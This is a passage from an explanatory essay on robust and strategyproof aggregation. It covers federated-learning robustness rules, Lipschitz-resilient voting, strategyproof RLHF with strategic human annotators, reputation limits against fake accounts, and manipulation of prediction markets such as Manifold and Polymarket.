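They found the same problem in a test with 20 participants and no attackers. Some handwritten digits were much rarer than others in the data, and each participant had a different mix. Averaging the updates gave 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. When the participants had similar data, every rule scored at least 97.7%.

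Their remedy, called bucketing, puts the reports into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, the median's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 95.6%. But a single attacker can now distort a whole group's average. If the hundred heater reports go into random groups of five, the median of the group averages will usually be 0.2, the same as the ordinary mean. The electricians then have some effect, but so would 20 fake accounts. If those accounts could report any number, they would control the result, because about two-thirds of the groups would contain at least one of them. The median of the individual reports would have withstood up to 49 such accounts.

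In Malkani's hospital data, the robust rules reduced the influence of whichever centre differed most from the others, regardless of how much data it had. In each test, the rule assumed one attacker, but there were none. Among four hospitals that shared a model for diagnosing heart disease, a Swiss hospital with only 30 patients in the training data sent the most unusual updates. The robust rules cut its influence to between a half and two-thirds of an equal share. In the skin-lesion project, the largest centre sent unusual updates, and the median cut its influence to about half of an equal share.

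With every hospital given equal weight, the median lowered the skin model's accuracy from 49.6% to 44.3% but raised the heart model's from 70.9% to 72.8%. A different rule, centred clipping, caused almost no loss of accuracy in any of the three projects. It moves distant reports closer to a reference point and then averages everything, so an unusual hospital still pulls the result in its own direction, as does an attacker. In a project on breast cancer survival, an attack by the largest participant reduced a standard accuracy score by 8.7 points under centred clipping and 3.6 under the median. These comparisons cover only three projects and fairly simple models, but they suggest that a designer who accepts more damage during an attack can often avoid most of the accuracy loss at other times.

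### Limiting each rater's effect

Another approach limits each rater's influence without assuming a number of attackers. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) calls a rule *L*-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one rater's reports never changes any score by more than *L*. A group of *F* attackers can then move a score by at most *F* × *L*, even if they are the item's only raters. The mean and the median fail this test for any fixed *L*, since a single attacker can set the score of an item that nobody else rated.

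The paper proposes a modified median that passes. The *quadratically regularised median* takes the total distance that the ordinary median minimises and adds a penalty for moving away from a starting score of 0. It picks the *z* that minimises

*z*²/(2*L*) + the sum of |*z* − *x*| over all reports *x*.

Suppose *k* raters report 1 and *m* report 0. Between 0 and 1, the quantity to minimise is *z*²/(2*L*) + *k*(1 − *z*) + *mz*, and its slope is *z*/*L* + *m* − *k*. If *k* ≤ *m*, the slope is never negative in this range, so the minimum is at *z* = 0. If *k* > *m*, the quantity falls until *z* = (*k* − *m*)*L* and then rises. If that point lies beyond 1, the minimum is at 1, because moving further would increase both the penalty and the distance to every report. The result is 0 if *k* ≤ *m*, and otherwise the smaller of 1 and (*k* − *m*)*L*.

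| Raters reporting 1 | Raters reporting 0 | Ordinary median | Regularised, *L* = 0.05 | Regularised, *L* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The first two rows show why this rule suits products with few ratings, where four fake accounts can take over an ordinary median. But the rule restricts four electricians who outnumber three satisfied customers just as much. In the third row, the 20 electricians still have no effect, however large *L* is, because the rule limits how much each rater can move the result without guaranteeing that a rater will move it at all. In the last row, the smaller *L* restricts even a clear majority, which needs a lead of 100 raters to bring the score to 1.

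Choosing the starting score also means deciding which minority to favour before anyone has rated anything. If the safety office treated heaters as dangerous until raters showed otherwise, the rule would start from 1. With *L* = 0.01, the 80 satisfied customers, who outnumber the others by 60, would lower the score by 0.6, to 0.4. That is well above the office's threshold for an inquiry, so the office would investigate and find the faulty wire. But under the same rule, 20 fake accounts could keep a safe heater at 0.4.

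Limiting each rater's influence need not silence a minority. Allouah and colleagues also describe a modified mean that satisfies the same resilience condition and equals the ordinary mean once enough people take part. For scores between 0 and 1 and *L* = 0.1, 80 raters are enough. With 100 raters, the heater's score would be 0.2, and the electricians would have the same effect as on the ordinary mean. The modified mean can do this because Lipschitz resilience permits a small error for each attacker, whereas (*f*, κ)-robustness permits none when the honest raters agree. However, 20 fake accounts would also produce a score of 0.2.

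Allouah and colleagues' full voting method handles raters who score only a few items each and use the scale differently, such as a harsh critic and a generous one. They prove that it recovers an opinion that all raters share, provided that every pair of raters has some comparable scores and enough people rate each item. They conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient method can do the same for an opinion that only a majority of sufficiently active raters share. For a single item on a common scale, the formula above shows that a majority prevails once there are enough raters. A 51% majority among 5,000 raters has a lead of 100, which is enough to reach a score of 1 even with *L* = 0.01. If the conjecture is right, the obstacle must come from sparse ratings or differing scales, both of which are normal on large platforms.

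### Whether the honest average is the right target

In these results, κ measures distance from the honest average, which may itself be wrong. In the electricians' case, the average is 0.2, but the right answer is 1. Bareilles and colleagues acknowledge that goals other than closeness to this average lead to other measures of robustness.

Sometimes a designer wants the average of the honest participants' input. If a system measures how much people enjoyed a film, there may be no truth beyond that average for a minority to discover. Federated learning usually aims for a model that works well on average across the honest participants, and a hospital with rare cases contributes to that average without having to be right where the others are wrong.

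Where there is a separate truth, κ can understate harm or count an improvement as an error. When a rule ignores the electricians, κ counts an error of 0.2 instead of 1. The median moved the heart-disease model away from the average of the hospitals' updates, but the model became more accurate, perhaps because the Swiss hospital's updates, based on only 30 patients, were mostly noise.

Changing the target does not remove the conflict, because the argument from identical reports does not assume that the target is an average. A designer who cares only about the truth could reject the third premise and pick the 90th report in ascending order, but 20 fake accounts would then control the result, as in the heater example.

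## Rules under which lying does not pay

A rule that must withstand attackers who may report anything loses accuracy even when everyone is honest. Many dishonest raters are more predictable than such attackers. A strategic rater has a preferred result and lies only when doing so would bring the actual result closer to it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) lists influence and payment as two motives for crowd workers who give feedback to AI models. A designer who cannot recognise strategic raters may still be able to remove their reason for lying.

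A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting their view, whatever the others report.

### Five inspectors and a median

Suppose five inspectors must decide how many hours to test a new heater before it goes on sale. They favour 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 hours, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number. The table shows what the fifth inspector can achieve by lying.

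| Fifth inspector's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (honest) | 40 | 30 |
| 400 | 100 | 30 |
| 5 | 21 | 20 |

Reporting 400 gets the inspector exactly the 100 hours they wanted under the mean, but exaggerating gains them nothing under the median. An inspector above the median can move it only by reporting a number below it, which pushes the result further from what they want. Likewise, an inspector below the median can only push it up, and the one in the middle already has the result they want.

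This depends on what the inspectors want. If the fifth inspector thought a short test was a waste of money and no test was second best to 100 hours, reporting 5 would benefit that inspector.

Inspectors can't gain by exaggerating under the median, because it uses only which side of the result each report falls on. A report of 100 therefore counts for no more than a report of 31. This is true whether the fifth inspector is just cautious or has run a heater for 90 hours and watched it catch fire. Suppose a designer changed the rule so that a top report of 100 gave a result of 45, while a top report of 60 gave 35. An inspector who really wanted 60 hours would then gain by reporting 100, because 45 is closer to 60 than 35 is.

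A strategyproof rule can still be vulnerable to attack. Taking the highest report is strategyproof when each inspector wants the result near their own number, but a single attacker can set the result as high as they like. The definition also doesn't cover fake identities, so an attacker can still control a median by creating enough of them to outnumber everyone else.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

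Choosing between several AI responses is rarely like choosing a number on a line. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, independently, in 1975, proved that strategyproof rules are then almost useless. Their theorem has three conditions:

- At least three options can win.
- Raters may rank the options in any order.
- The reports always determine a single winner, and chance plays no part.

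Under these conditions, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the favourite of one fixed rater.

A simple vote can reward lying. Suppose five annotators vote for the best of three responses, A, B and C, and ties go to A. Two vote for A and two for B. The fifth likes C best, then B, then A. An honest vote for C leaves a tie, which A wins, but a false vote for B makes B the winner.

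The theorem depends on each of its conditions. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, points out that it fails for two options, where a simple majority vote is strategyproof. The theorem does not apply to the median because the inspectors' preferences follow a line. A rule can also avoid the theorem by using a lottery. A *random dictatorship* draws one rater at random and adopts that rater's favourite, so nobody gains by naming anything else. With the hundred heater raters, it would follow the twenty electricians 20% of the time, and would follow twenty fake accounts just as often.

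Lederer (2025) explains in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that Gibbard extended the analysis to lotteries in 1977. His result implies that, with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that treats all voters equally and always picks a unanimous favourite. Random dictatorship selects a voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite, so a response that 99 of 100 annotators think is the worst on offer and one thinks is the best still has a 1% chance of winning.

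Lederer proposes a less erratic rule that picks an option outright when all but *k* voters rank it first, and otherwise holds the lottery. It is strategyproof only for voters with a strong favourite, meaning that the gap between their first and second choices is at least *k* times the gap between their second and last. With *k* = 20, twenty dissenting electricians have no effect on the result, much as under a rule built to withstand twenty attackers.

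### One strategic annotator

Preference training gives annotators similar reasons to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that standard RLHF can behave like a Borda count, in which an option scores a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. A voter can help their favourite by falsely ranking a close rival last.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They describe each response by a list of features, such as how detailed or how friendly it is. A response's value to an annotator is a weighted sum of these features, and each annotator has their own weights. Annotators lie by choosing between responses as if they had different weights. The developer wants the policy (the trained model's way of responding) that gives annotators the highest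 average value.

In one of their examples, the first annotator cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Response A has half a unit of each feature. Response B has three-quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both annotators are honest, A wins with a total value of 1, against 0.75 for B. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike feature 2, reporting a weight of −1 for it, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The value the first annotator actually gets then rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

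The harm can be much greater. In the paper's worst case, ten of eleven annotators value response A at about 0.1 each. The eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B, which also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care about that feature with the maximum allowed weight of 1, the eleventh annotator makes B win narrowly, and the total value falls from about 1 to 0.01. This example uses Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing proposal for combining annotators' estimated rewards. The loss is this large partly because the honest annotators' preferences are weak. If each of the ten valued A at 1, a single annotator limited to the same maximum weight could not outweigh them.

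### What strategyproof training must give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that with *k* annotators, and values between 0 and 1, any strategyproof training method will in some cases fall short of the best average value by at least (*k* − 1)/*k*. In some cases it will achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best value, which is 1% for 100 annotators.

The proof turns a vote into a training problem.

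1. Each option in the vote becomes a response. An annotator's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice just under 1, and everything else almost nothing.
2. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule it produces. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule either has a dictator or can only ever choose between two responses.
3. Suppose there is a dictator who likes A best and B almost as much, while everyone else likes B best and A least. The method picks A, with an average value of about 1/*k*, although B's average is almost 1.
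4. Suppose instead that only two responses can ever win. In some cases everyone will value both at almost nothing and agree on a better one.

This works for a method that always picks a single response, given enough data to learn each annotator's weights exactly. But language models usually generate words partly at random, so the result also needs a theorem about lotteries, and the published proof has gaps there.

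Kleine Buening and colleagues' argument about lotteries assumes that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options. Gibbard's 1977 theorem, as stated in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013), also permits other rules, such as drawing an annotator at random and then tossing a coin between that person's top two responses. In the case they use for lotteries, every annotator has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. The coin-toss rule would pick the shared response half the time and achieve just over half of the best value.

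A different case repairs this step. In it, each annotator has 99 private favourites, all worth nearly 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and the shared response comes just below them. A strategyproof lottery that uses only rankings and treats all responses alike can't raise a response's chance of winning when an annotator ranks it lower. The shared response therefore wins only about 1% of the time, and longer lists of favourites would reduce its chances further.

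The other gap, which is harder to close, is that Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers only lotteries that depend on rankings, whereas a training method can also respond to how strongly people prefer one response to another. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen reported in 2013 that nobody had an equivalent theorem for rules that use this information. They could prove only that no strategyproof rule guarantees 94% of the best total value. The proof therefore establishes the 1/*k* limit for methods without randomness and for lotteries based on rankings, but not for every other method.

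The limit for lotteries also applies only when there are many options. With only three options, values scaled from 0 to 1 and many voters, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a strategyproof lottery that guarantees at least 66% of the best total value. This helps little with language models, which can write an enormous number of different responses.

### The Pessimistic Median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps.

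1. For each annotator separately, find the weights that make their choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind that annotator's choices. More choices make the region smaller.
3. Pick one point from every region and take the median of each weight separately. Repeating this for all possible picks gives a set of plausible medians.
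4. Score each policy by its value under whichever plausible median is worst for it. This is the pessimistic part.
5. Choose the policy with the best score.

The central assumption is that a policy can set the average amount of each feature independently, anywhere within its range. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative. With an odd number of annotators and perfectly known weights, this is a separate majority vote on each feature. Each vote has only two options, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply.

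Estimated weights leave some room for manipulation, because an error can change a median's sign. If an annotator makes *n* choices and there are *d* features, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gain from lying is at most a constant times

κ · √((*d* + log(*k*/δ)) / *n*).

Here κ is smaller when the annotator's comparisons cover the range of possible policies well. Quadrupling the number of choices per annotator halves the main factor in this limit.

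One of the two parts of the accuracy guarantee is an error term that grows in proportion to *k*/√*n*, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where *k* is the number of annotators and *n* is the number of choices each one makes. Doubling the number of annotators therefore requires about four times as many choices from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep this term from growing.

The other part is supposed to shrink as more annotators join, because the median of their weights should approach the mean. This fails if opinion is skewed. Suppose 80% of annotators give detail a weight of 0.1 and 20% give it −0.9. The median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.1, and adding annotators with the same mix of views changes neither. The method would make responses as detailed as possible, although annotators would on average be better off with as little detail as possible. The lemma behind the guarantee covers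 all distributions without heavy tails, including this one, so it needs a further condition, such as symmetry.

### Do the assumptions fit language models?

The least plausible assumption is that features are independent. A response can't be both as thorough and as short as possible, and clearer instructions for a dangerous experiment are also more dangerous. When features trade off, an annotator can lie about one to get more of another, as the first annotator did in the two-response example.

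The method also assumes that the features are known in advance and that value is a weighted sum of them. Reward models for language are neural networks that learn their own features, usually from the annotators' choices, so a dishonest annotator might influence the features as well as the weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave more complicated reward functions to future work and report no experiments. Even with known features, √(*d*/*n*) would be 1 if there were 1,000 features and each annotator made 1,000 choices, and the limit on the gain from lying would probably be too loose to deter anyone.

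Annotators may not have fixed weights to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often have no stable preference on complex, value-laden questions. It is unclear what a truthful report on those questions would be.

Later stages of training can also undo a careful design. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that a policy trained on a reward model with good aggregation properties may not share them. Kleine Buening and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining strategyproofness in terms of the final policy, but their guarantee assumes that training finds exactly the best-scoring policy.

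### When everyone tells the truth

Even a strategyproof rule constrains only the raters. A developer can still change the result, without anyone lying, by choosing whom to ask. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) is about steering a model's judgments with honest feedback.

The theory also treats each annotator's preferences as correct for that annotator. It is designed for people who want different things, but the electricians and the satisfied heater customers both want dangerous heaters kept off the market. Neither group has a reason to lie under a median, so everyone reports truthfully and the median is still 0. Similarly, the 20% of annotators who strongly dislike detailed responses might be chemists who know that the details are wrong, but the Pessimistic Median method would treat their objection as a minority taste.

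## Influence earned by accuracy or backed by money

The chemists outvoted by a median may later prove to be right. If the platform learns that they were, it can give them more influence the next time they object. It can keep a record of each rater's accuracy, or let raters bet money so that accurate ones have more to bet later. Either way, a few well-informed people can eventually outweigh a crowd, but they first need a track record or money.

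### The Influence Limiter

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a way to keep such a record for recommender systems. Its algorithm, the Influence Limiter, adjusts predictions of how much one person, the target, will like each item.

1. The system starts with a prediction for the item. Other people's ratings arrive one at a time, and each one changes the prediction.
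2. The system records how much each rating changed it.
3. When the target later rates the item, the system checks each change. A rater gains credit if the change reduced the prediction's error and loses credit if it increased the error.
4. On the next item, the system shrinks the rater's change so that the most harm it could do is no greater than the rater's net credit so far plus a small allowance, *c*/*n*.

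The order of the ratings matters because raters earn credit only for improving on the prediction that existed when they rated. A fake account that repeats what earlier raters established barely changes the prediction, so it earns little credit and builds a reputation slowly.

Resnick and Sami call a system (*n*, *c*)-robust if an attacker with up to *n* fake identities can do at most *c* in total immediate damage across all items, where the designer chooses *n* and *c*. The Influence Limiter meets this standard, under mild assumptions about the attack, because each account's balance limits the harm it can do. Each account starts with a balance of *c*/*n*, so *n* accounts can do at most *c* of net harm. An attacker can rate honestly to build a reputation and then use it to do harm, but the earlier improvements offset the later harm.

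This guarantee holds no matter how few honest raters an item has, unlike the median's protection. Resnick and Sami add that a rater who wants to maximize their future influence should rate honestly.

If *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, a newcomer starts with an allowance of 0.001. Suppose the system predicts the probability that an item is good, and the error is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for good, 0 for bad). A prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 either way. If the newcomer raised it to 1 and the item were bad, the error would rise to 1, and that harm of 0.75 is 750 times the allowance. The system therefore lets the newcomer raise the prediction only to about 0.501. If the item is good, the newcomer earns almost 0.001 in credit, which nearly doubles the allowance for the next item.

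The table follows a newcomer who is right every time about items that start at 0.5.

| Correct ratings so far | Credit plus allowance | Highest prediction the rater can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.516 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.676 |
| 10 | 0.551 | 0.895 |
| 11 | 0.790 | 1 |

Being right against a confident prediction earns more credit. If the system gives an item a 10% chance of being good and it turns out to be good, a newcomer who pushed the prediction up earns more than eight times the allowance. This helps a correct minority build a record quickly. But twenty electricians who join the site to report the faulty heater have no credit yet, so together they can raise a predicted 50% chance of danger only to about 52%, the same as twenty fake accounts could.

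### What honest newcomers lose

A system that ignored every rating would be perfectly secure, so Resnick and Sami also measure how much useful information the limits discard. They prove that the total loss from one honest rater, over all the items they ever rate, is O(log(*n*/*c*)), meaning at most a constant times log(*n*/*c*) when *n*/*c* is large. Preparing for a million fake identities instead of a thousand only doubles the logarithm, and the newcomer in the table would need about ten more correct ratings to reach full influence.

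They also prove a matching lower bound of Ω(log(*n*/*c*)). In the worst case, every (*n*, *c*)-robust system must discard at least a constant times log(*n*/*c*) of information from each honest rater. A better algorithm could therefore reduce the loss by only a constant factor.

The proof uses attackers who guess at random, because the system can't tell an informed newcomer from a lucky guesser. A simpler system might ignore newcomers until they have been right several times in a row and then give them full influence. If 1,000 fake accounts guess about items that are equally likely to be good or bad, about 500 will be right the first time, 250 the first two times and four the first eight times. An expert with eight correct answers has the same record as those four accounts.

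With full influence, a random guess adds 0.25 to the error on average, because it turns an error of 0.25 into either 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the four accounts each guess on one more item, they add about 1 in total, the most damage allowed when *c* = 1. The system therefore has to ignore everyone, including experts, for at least eight items. With a million fake accounts, it has to ignore everyone for 18.

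The wait grows without limit as the number of fake identities increases. Resnick and Sami conclude that a recommender able to withstand any number of fake identities would have to discard all the information from honest raters, and so would be useless.

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, presents a system that can withstand an unlimited number of fake identities "over time". This does not contradict the theorem, because the losses still depend on *M*, the largest number of fake identities that vote on any one item. A user follows O(*D* log *M*) bad recommendations, where *D* is roughly the smallest number of honest users whose votes cover most of the good items. *D* tends to be small on real sites, because a few enthusiasts vote on many items.

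For each user, DSybil records whose votes have led that user to good items. Yu and colleagues tested it on a year of data from Digg, a site where readers vote for news stories. About 12% of its recommendations were bad when each story had up to 10 billion fake votes and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The share was about 4% for users who had used the system for a month before the attack began.

When the voters a user already trusts are providing enough help, DSybil stops increasing its trust in anyone. This prevents fake accounts from gaining trust by voting for stories that trusted voters have already found, but it also prevents honest newcomers from gaining trust that way.

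A user's own ratings also give some protection. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) proves that, in a broad class of recommenders called linear, attackers can distort the predictions for a user by at most (1/*m*) ln(1/(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the share of the data that is false and *m* is the number of products the user has rated. If a fifth of the data is false, the limit is about 0.022 for a user with 10 ratings and 0.0022 for one with 100. Each new rating makes it clearer whether the honest or the false data fit the user's taste.

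### What verifying identity buys

Identity checks let a designer choose a smaller *n*, the possible number of fake identities. Reducing *n* from a million to a thousand shortens an accurate rater's period of limited influence by about ten items, a modest gain for someone who rates items for years. However, it multiplies a newcomer's allowance on the first item by a thousand, because that allowance is *c*/*n*.

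Suppose the safety office accepts reports only from licensed electricians and is confident that no attacker controls more than 20 licences. With *c* = 1, each electrician starts with an allowance of 0.05, so twenty of them can move a prediction from 0.5 to 1 even though none has a record. Verification is therefore most valuable for people who have something important to report and have never reported before. An attacker who obtains 20 licences can completely mislead the office only once.

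Yu and colleagues describe the drawbacks of the usual checks against fake accounts. Asking for a passport or credit card raises privacy concerns and scares users away. Text-message codes fail if the attacker has cheap phone accounts, and an attacker can repost picture puzzles on another website for its visitors to solve. Charging for each account undermines the openness that makes recommendation sites popular.

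Other defences use friendships between accounts. They assume that an attacker can easily create accounts but has trouble persuading real people to befriend them. At best, these defences limit the number of fake accounts to roughly the number of links between honest and attacker-controlled accounts. That may still be too many, because often only 1% of honest users vote on an item. If each user has ten friends, an attacker who takes over 0.1% of honest accounts gains enough links to support as many fake accounts as there are honest voters.

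DSybil needs only a loose limit on *M*, so it can use a less demanding check. When the votes on an item pass a threshold, such as a billion, every voting account must solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so an attacker with 10 billion accounts would need about a million computers.

### What a track record leaves out

The Influence Limiter counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. In the news-site experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, it would have penalized an attacker for one false upvote but not for its effect on later readers' votes. Resnick and Sami consider delayed effects a greater danger for recommenders than for markets, because an attacker can easily work out how a well-known algorithm will respond to a false rating.

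The guarantee also adds up harm across items as if every item mattered equally. An attacker could earn credit by rating a hundred kettles accurately, then use it to promote one dangerous heater. The total error would stay within the bound, but better advice about kettles would not make up for a house fire caused by the heater.

Raters also earn credit only after the target tries an item and rates it, so a successful warning can prevent the test that would have proved it right. If a platform instead credits raters for agreeing with the eventual combined verdict, as Community Notes partly does, a correct minority loses credit whenever the majority outvotes it.

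The first people to warn about a new kind of harm have no track record on that harm. The electricians may have been right about wiring for years, but the platform must still decide whether that record applies to a new type of battery. If the platform counts it, attackers can also earn influence on easy questions and use it on other topics, but if it doesn't, everyone starts again with the minimum allowance.

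One response is to let a minority protect itself without convincing anyone else. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol for users who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and this guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if different groups have incompatible tastes. The electricians could rely on one another's judgments under such a system, but the eighty satisfied customers would not have to follow them.

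### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people back their views with money. They trade shares that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so observers usually read a price of 5 cents as a 5% chance. If shares in a recall of the heater trade at about that price, an electrician who has seen the faulty wire can buy them and make about 95 cents on each if the recall happens. Buying raises the price, so a single trader can outweigh many others, but they lose money if they are wrong.

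*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes how trading works on Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users in late 2023. Users trade with a program that holds *Y* "yes" shares and *N* "no" shares. In the simplest case, the price of a "yes" share is *N*/(*N* + *Y*). When someone spends *x* on "yes", the program adds *x* shares of each kind to its stock, then gives the buyer enough "yes" shares to return the product *Y* × *N* to its previous value.

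If the program holds 1,000 of each kind of share, the price is 0.5. Raising it to 0.55 costs 105.5 units and buys 201 shares. A trader who knows that the event will happen almost doubles their money. If the event has a 50% chance, a manipulator who makes the same trade gets shares worth 100.5 units on average, and so expects to lose only 5 units. A manipulator who raises the price to 0.6 expects to lose about 21 units. Doubling the distortion therefore roughly quadruples the expected loss, and small distortions cost little.

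Traders' wealth also reflects their track record, because accurate traders win money from inaccurate ones. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) measures this effect for traders who bet the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. It measures error by log loss, which is ln(1/*p*) when a forecaster gave probability *p* to what happened.

Let *L* be the market's total loss over a series of questions, *Lᵢ* the total loss of trader *i*'s own forecasts, and *wᵢ* the trader's starting share of all the money. The trader's final share is *wᵢ* · e^(*L* − *Lᵢ*). Nobody can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and therefore

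*L* ≤ *Lᵢ* + ln(1/*wᵢ*).

If the best forecaster starts with a thousandth of the money, the market's total loss exceeds that forecaster's by at most ln(1,000), or about 6.9, however many questions there are. Resnick and Sami's bound has the same logarithm, but with the allowance *c*/*n* in place of the starting share *wᵢ*.

Fake identities give no such advantage in a market, because $100 divided among a hundred accounts is still $100. *Reputation markets* (2008), which applies the idea to online ratings, also argues that extra pseudonyms do not help a manipulator, and that any distortion costs the manipulator money that goes to other users. A market therefore doesn't need the identity checks that track records do, but it gives rich traders more influence than poor ones.

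### Why a manipulator might improve the price

In the laboratory experiment in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a reason to push the price up. Those traders made higher offers, but the others changed the prices at which they would trade, and the market was no less accurate than without manipulators.

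Hanson and Oprea (2009) offer a theoretical explanation in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. In their model, the manipulator wants the price to be near some target, and the other traders know the target's average but not its exact value. They allow for the average, so a predictable bias has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part makes the manipulator trade at bad prices, which gives informed traders more to win. More traders then find it worthwhile to investigate the question, and average accuracy can rise.

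Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* distinguishes this average effect from the effect of a particular trade. If other traders suspect a buyer knows something, the purchase raises the price whether or not their suspicion is correct. Accuracy improves only on average, over everything a manipulator might want and all the information traders might have. The post presents this as a reasonable presumption, not a guarantee.

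The heater problem therefore remains in any one market, because an electrician and a rival manufacturer can place identical orders and the price responds to both in the same way. The theory relies on a third person who opens the casing and bets against whichever of them is wrong. That person needs access to the heater and enough money to trade, whereas traders in the model have no budget limits. If only the twenty electricians can recognise the fault, a larger reward for research will not produce many more informed traders.

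Other laboratory experiments, reported in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), provide evidence against the view that these markets withstand manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi question how much laboratory markets reveal, whatever their results, since they usually involve a few groups of students betting on abstract questions, such as the number of balls in an urn.

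### Bets on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi tested manipulation on a much larger scale. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they chose 817 Manifold markets on politics, war, AI, sport and other subjects. In a random third they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by five percentage points, in another third they bought "no" shares until it fell by five points, and they left the rest alone. Because they assigned markets to the groups at random, any later difference between the groups must come from the bets or from chance.

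| Time since the bets | Average price gap between "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders reversed about a quarter of the manipulation's effect in a week and less than half in two months. This contradicts the earlier view that traders quickly undo manipulation. In the 1990s, for example, Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled bets on racehorses, and their effect seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

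Busier markets recovered faster. After a week, the gap was 4.9 points in markets with more trading over the previous day and 8.1 in quieter ones. It was 5.3 points in markets whose question was also on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and 7.7 in the others, though this difference could more easily be due to chance. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the effect had disappeared.

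These markets were small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the bet. Rasooly and Rozzi also left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move. Users could not cash out this currency, but they could donate it to charity at 100 units to the dollar, so each bet cost at most $2. A follow-up with 110 markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave similar results over six days. Its bets averaged $15.72 and moved prices by four points.

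Nobody has run such an experiment on the largest exchanges. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a shift of the same size might last longer there, because it would cost more to undo and would look more like the result of informed trading.

Their model shows why this persistence is hard to remove without also discounting informed trades. Each trader's belief is a weighted average of their own opinion and the market price, with weight λ on the price. If λ is 1, traders accept the new price entirely and never reverse the manipulation. If λ is 0, they ignore what the price might reveal, and more of the manipulation disappears. But λ applies to every trade, including an electrician's, so traders who resist all unexplained price changes also resist the correct ones.

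### The 2024 Polymarket bets

In the weeks before the November 2024 US presidential election, four accounts bet heavily on Donald Trump at Polymarket, an exchange that uses cryptocurrency. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader* (2024) reported that one French trader controlled all four and had bet more than $45 million. The bets raised Trump's odds, and some observers feared that whoever placed them wanted to change voters' perceptions of the race.

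The trader, who called himself Théo, denied having any political aim. He thought polls were underestimating Trump, as they had in 2016 and 2020 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *The French 'whale' who made massive pro-Trump bets*). He said he had split his bets into many small ones to keep the price from rising while he bought. One of his accounts placed more than 450 bets in ten hours.

This behaviour is some evidence against manipulation, because someone trying to change public opinion wants the price to move, while someone seeking a profit wants it to stay low until they finish buying. According to NBC Philadelphia, Polymarket said that its own inquiry, which involved outside experts, had found no sign of manipulation. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but no published evidence contradicts it.

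Trump won, and The Daily Beast's *How One Polymarket Gambler's Big Bet on Trump Paid Off* put Théo's profit at up to $85 million. The winning bet does not prove that Théo knew more than other traders. If the race was really even, someone with no special knowledge who bet on Trump had a 50% chance of looking just as knowledgeable. An observer, like the Influence Limiter, would need many such bets to tell an expert from a lucky guesser.

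Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every transaction in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed, and found that a well-funded trader had made a sustained attempt to manipulate the market, with modest success. The market's forecasts were still highly accurate. A manipulator can therefore distort a price without making it useless, at least when traders can compare it with polls and other forecasts.

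### Wealth is not knowledge

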